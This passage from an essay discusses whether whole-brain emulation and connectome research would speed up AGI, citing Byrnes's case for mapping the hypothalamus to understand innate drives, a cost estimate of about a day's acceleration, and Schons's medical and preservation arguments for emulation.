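Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would probably produce dangerous knowledge first, but he defends mapping whole brains. He thinks the cortex uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. Anyone who wants to discover that algorithm can study a small piece, as thousands of laboratories already do, so a map of the whole brain would add little.

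Byrnes is more interested in the parts of the brain that produce innate drives, such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. These parts, which include the hypothalamus, contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions. He estimates that researchers characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

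Byrnes hopes this research will help people give a brain-like AGI good motives. Developers can build a capable AI without knowing how compassion works, so they may never do the research unless somebody pushes for it. He would like a basic human connectome by about 2040, though he thinks it could take until 2050 or later.

The critic is less confident that anyone can separate safe from dangerous brain research. Some researchers who set out to make AI safer have ended up making it more capable, which their funders did not foresee. A whole-brain map would also include the cortex. Byrnes replies that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal closely rather than reject them all. His argument seems sound for the innate drives, and a project could lower the risk further by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex.

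### About a day's acceleration

The strategy memo's author estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. Suppose AGI is N years away, the world spends $1.5 billion a year on neuroscience that could be relevant to AI, and neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress. If the $100 million is as useful to AI as the rest of that spending, it brings AGI forward by

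365 × N × 0.03 × 0.1 / (1.5 × N) ≈ 0.7 days

N cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on how far away AGI is. Under the memo's most generous assumptions, the answer rises to about four days.

The 3 percent comes partly from a list of 20 major advances in AI. According to the memo, neuroscience played a direct role in only two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, which is widely used to process images. But this record may be a poor guide to the effects of successful emulation research, because nobody has yet emulated enough of a brain to be useful to AI developers.

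The calculation also assumes that every dollar has the same effect, whereas the critic fears a single large discovery. If $100 million had even a 1 percent chance of producing an insight that brought AGI forward by three years, the average acceleration would be 11 days. By the memo's estimate, the same money would bring emulation forward by only about nine days. Those nine days would also matter only if a moratorium were in force and about to collapse, whereas AGI would arrive earlier with or without one.

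### Reasons to pursue emulation even if AGI comes first

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons gives several reasons to pursue emulation that don't depend on it arriving before AGI. Researchers could run some experiments on an emulation before trying them on animals or people, for instance in mental health research. They could also study how brains solve problems and borrow the solutions, much as chemists have developed drugs from substances found in nature. Emulations could also help researchers quickly test ideas about how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness, which nobody yet understands.

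How soon emulations help medicine depends on the illness. A frozen emulation of a mouse might be enough to study how a seizure spreads, which takes seconds or minutes. Antidepressants usually take weeks to work, so testing one would require an emulation that accurately models learning and slow chemical changes. AGI might find treatments without emulating anyone, but it would still need data about living brains. Recordings and connectomes collected now could therefore still be useful then.

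Schons acknowledges there are other ways to study disease and consciousness, but thinks emulations would be easy to manipulate, like a computer model, and realistic, like an actual brain. An emulation accurate enough for research on depression might also be able to suffer from it, in which case researchers would need to treat it more like a patient than like software.

If humanity gets through the arrival of AGI safely, people will have to decide what to do with a much larger economy and perhaps very long lives. Emulated people could take part in those decisions and spend centuries thinking about them. This is less urgent than AI safety, so researchers who worry about speeding up AGI could leave human emulation until later.

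Someone who is dying cannot wait for AGI, but if technicians could preserve her brain's structure and molecules well enough, a later civilisation could scan it. Finding out now which features of the brain must be preserved would therefore help her more than building the first emulation a few years sooner. Researchers could study this by training animals, preserving their brains by different methods, and checking which memories they can still find in the tissue.
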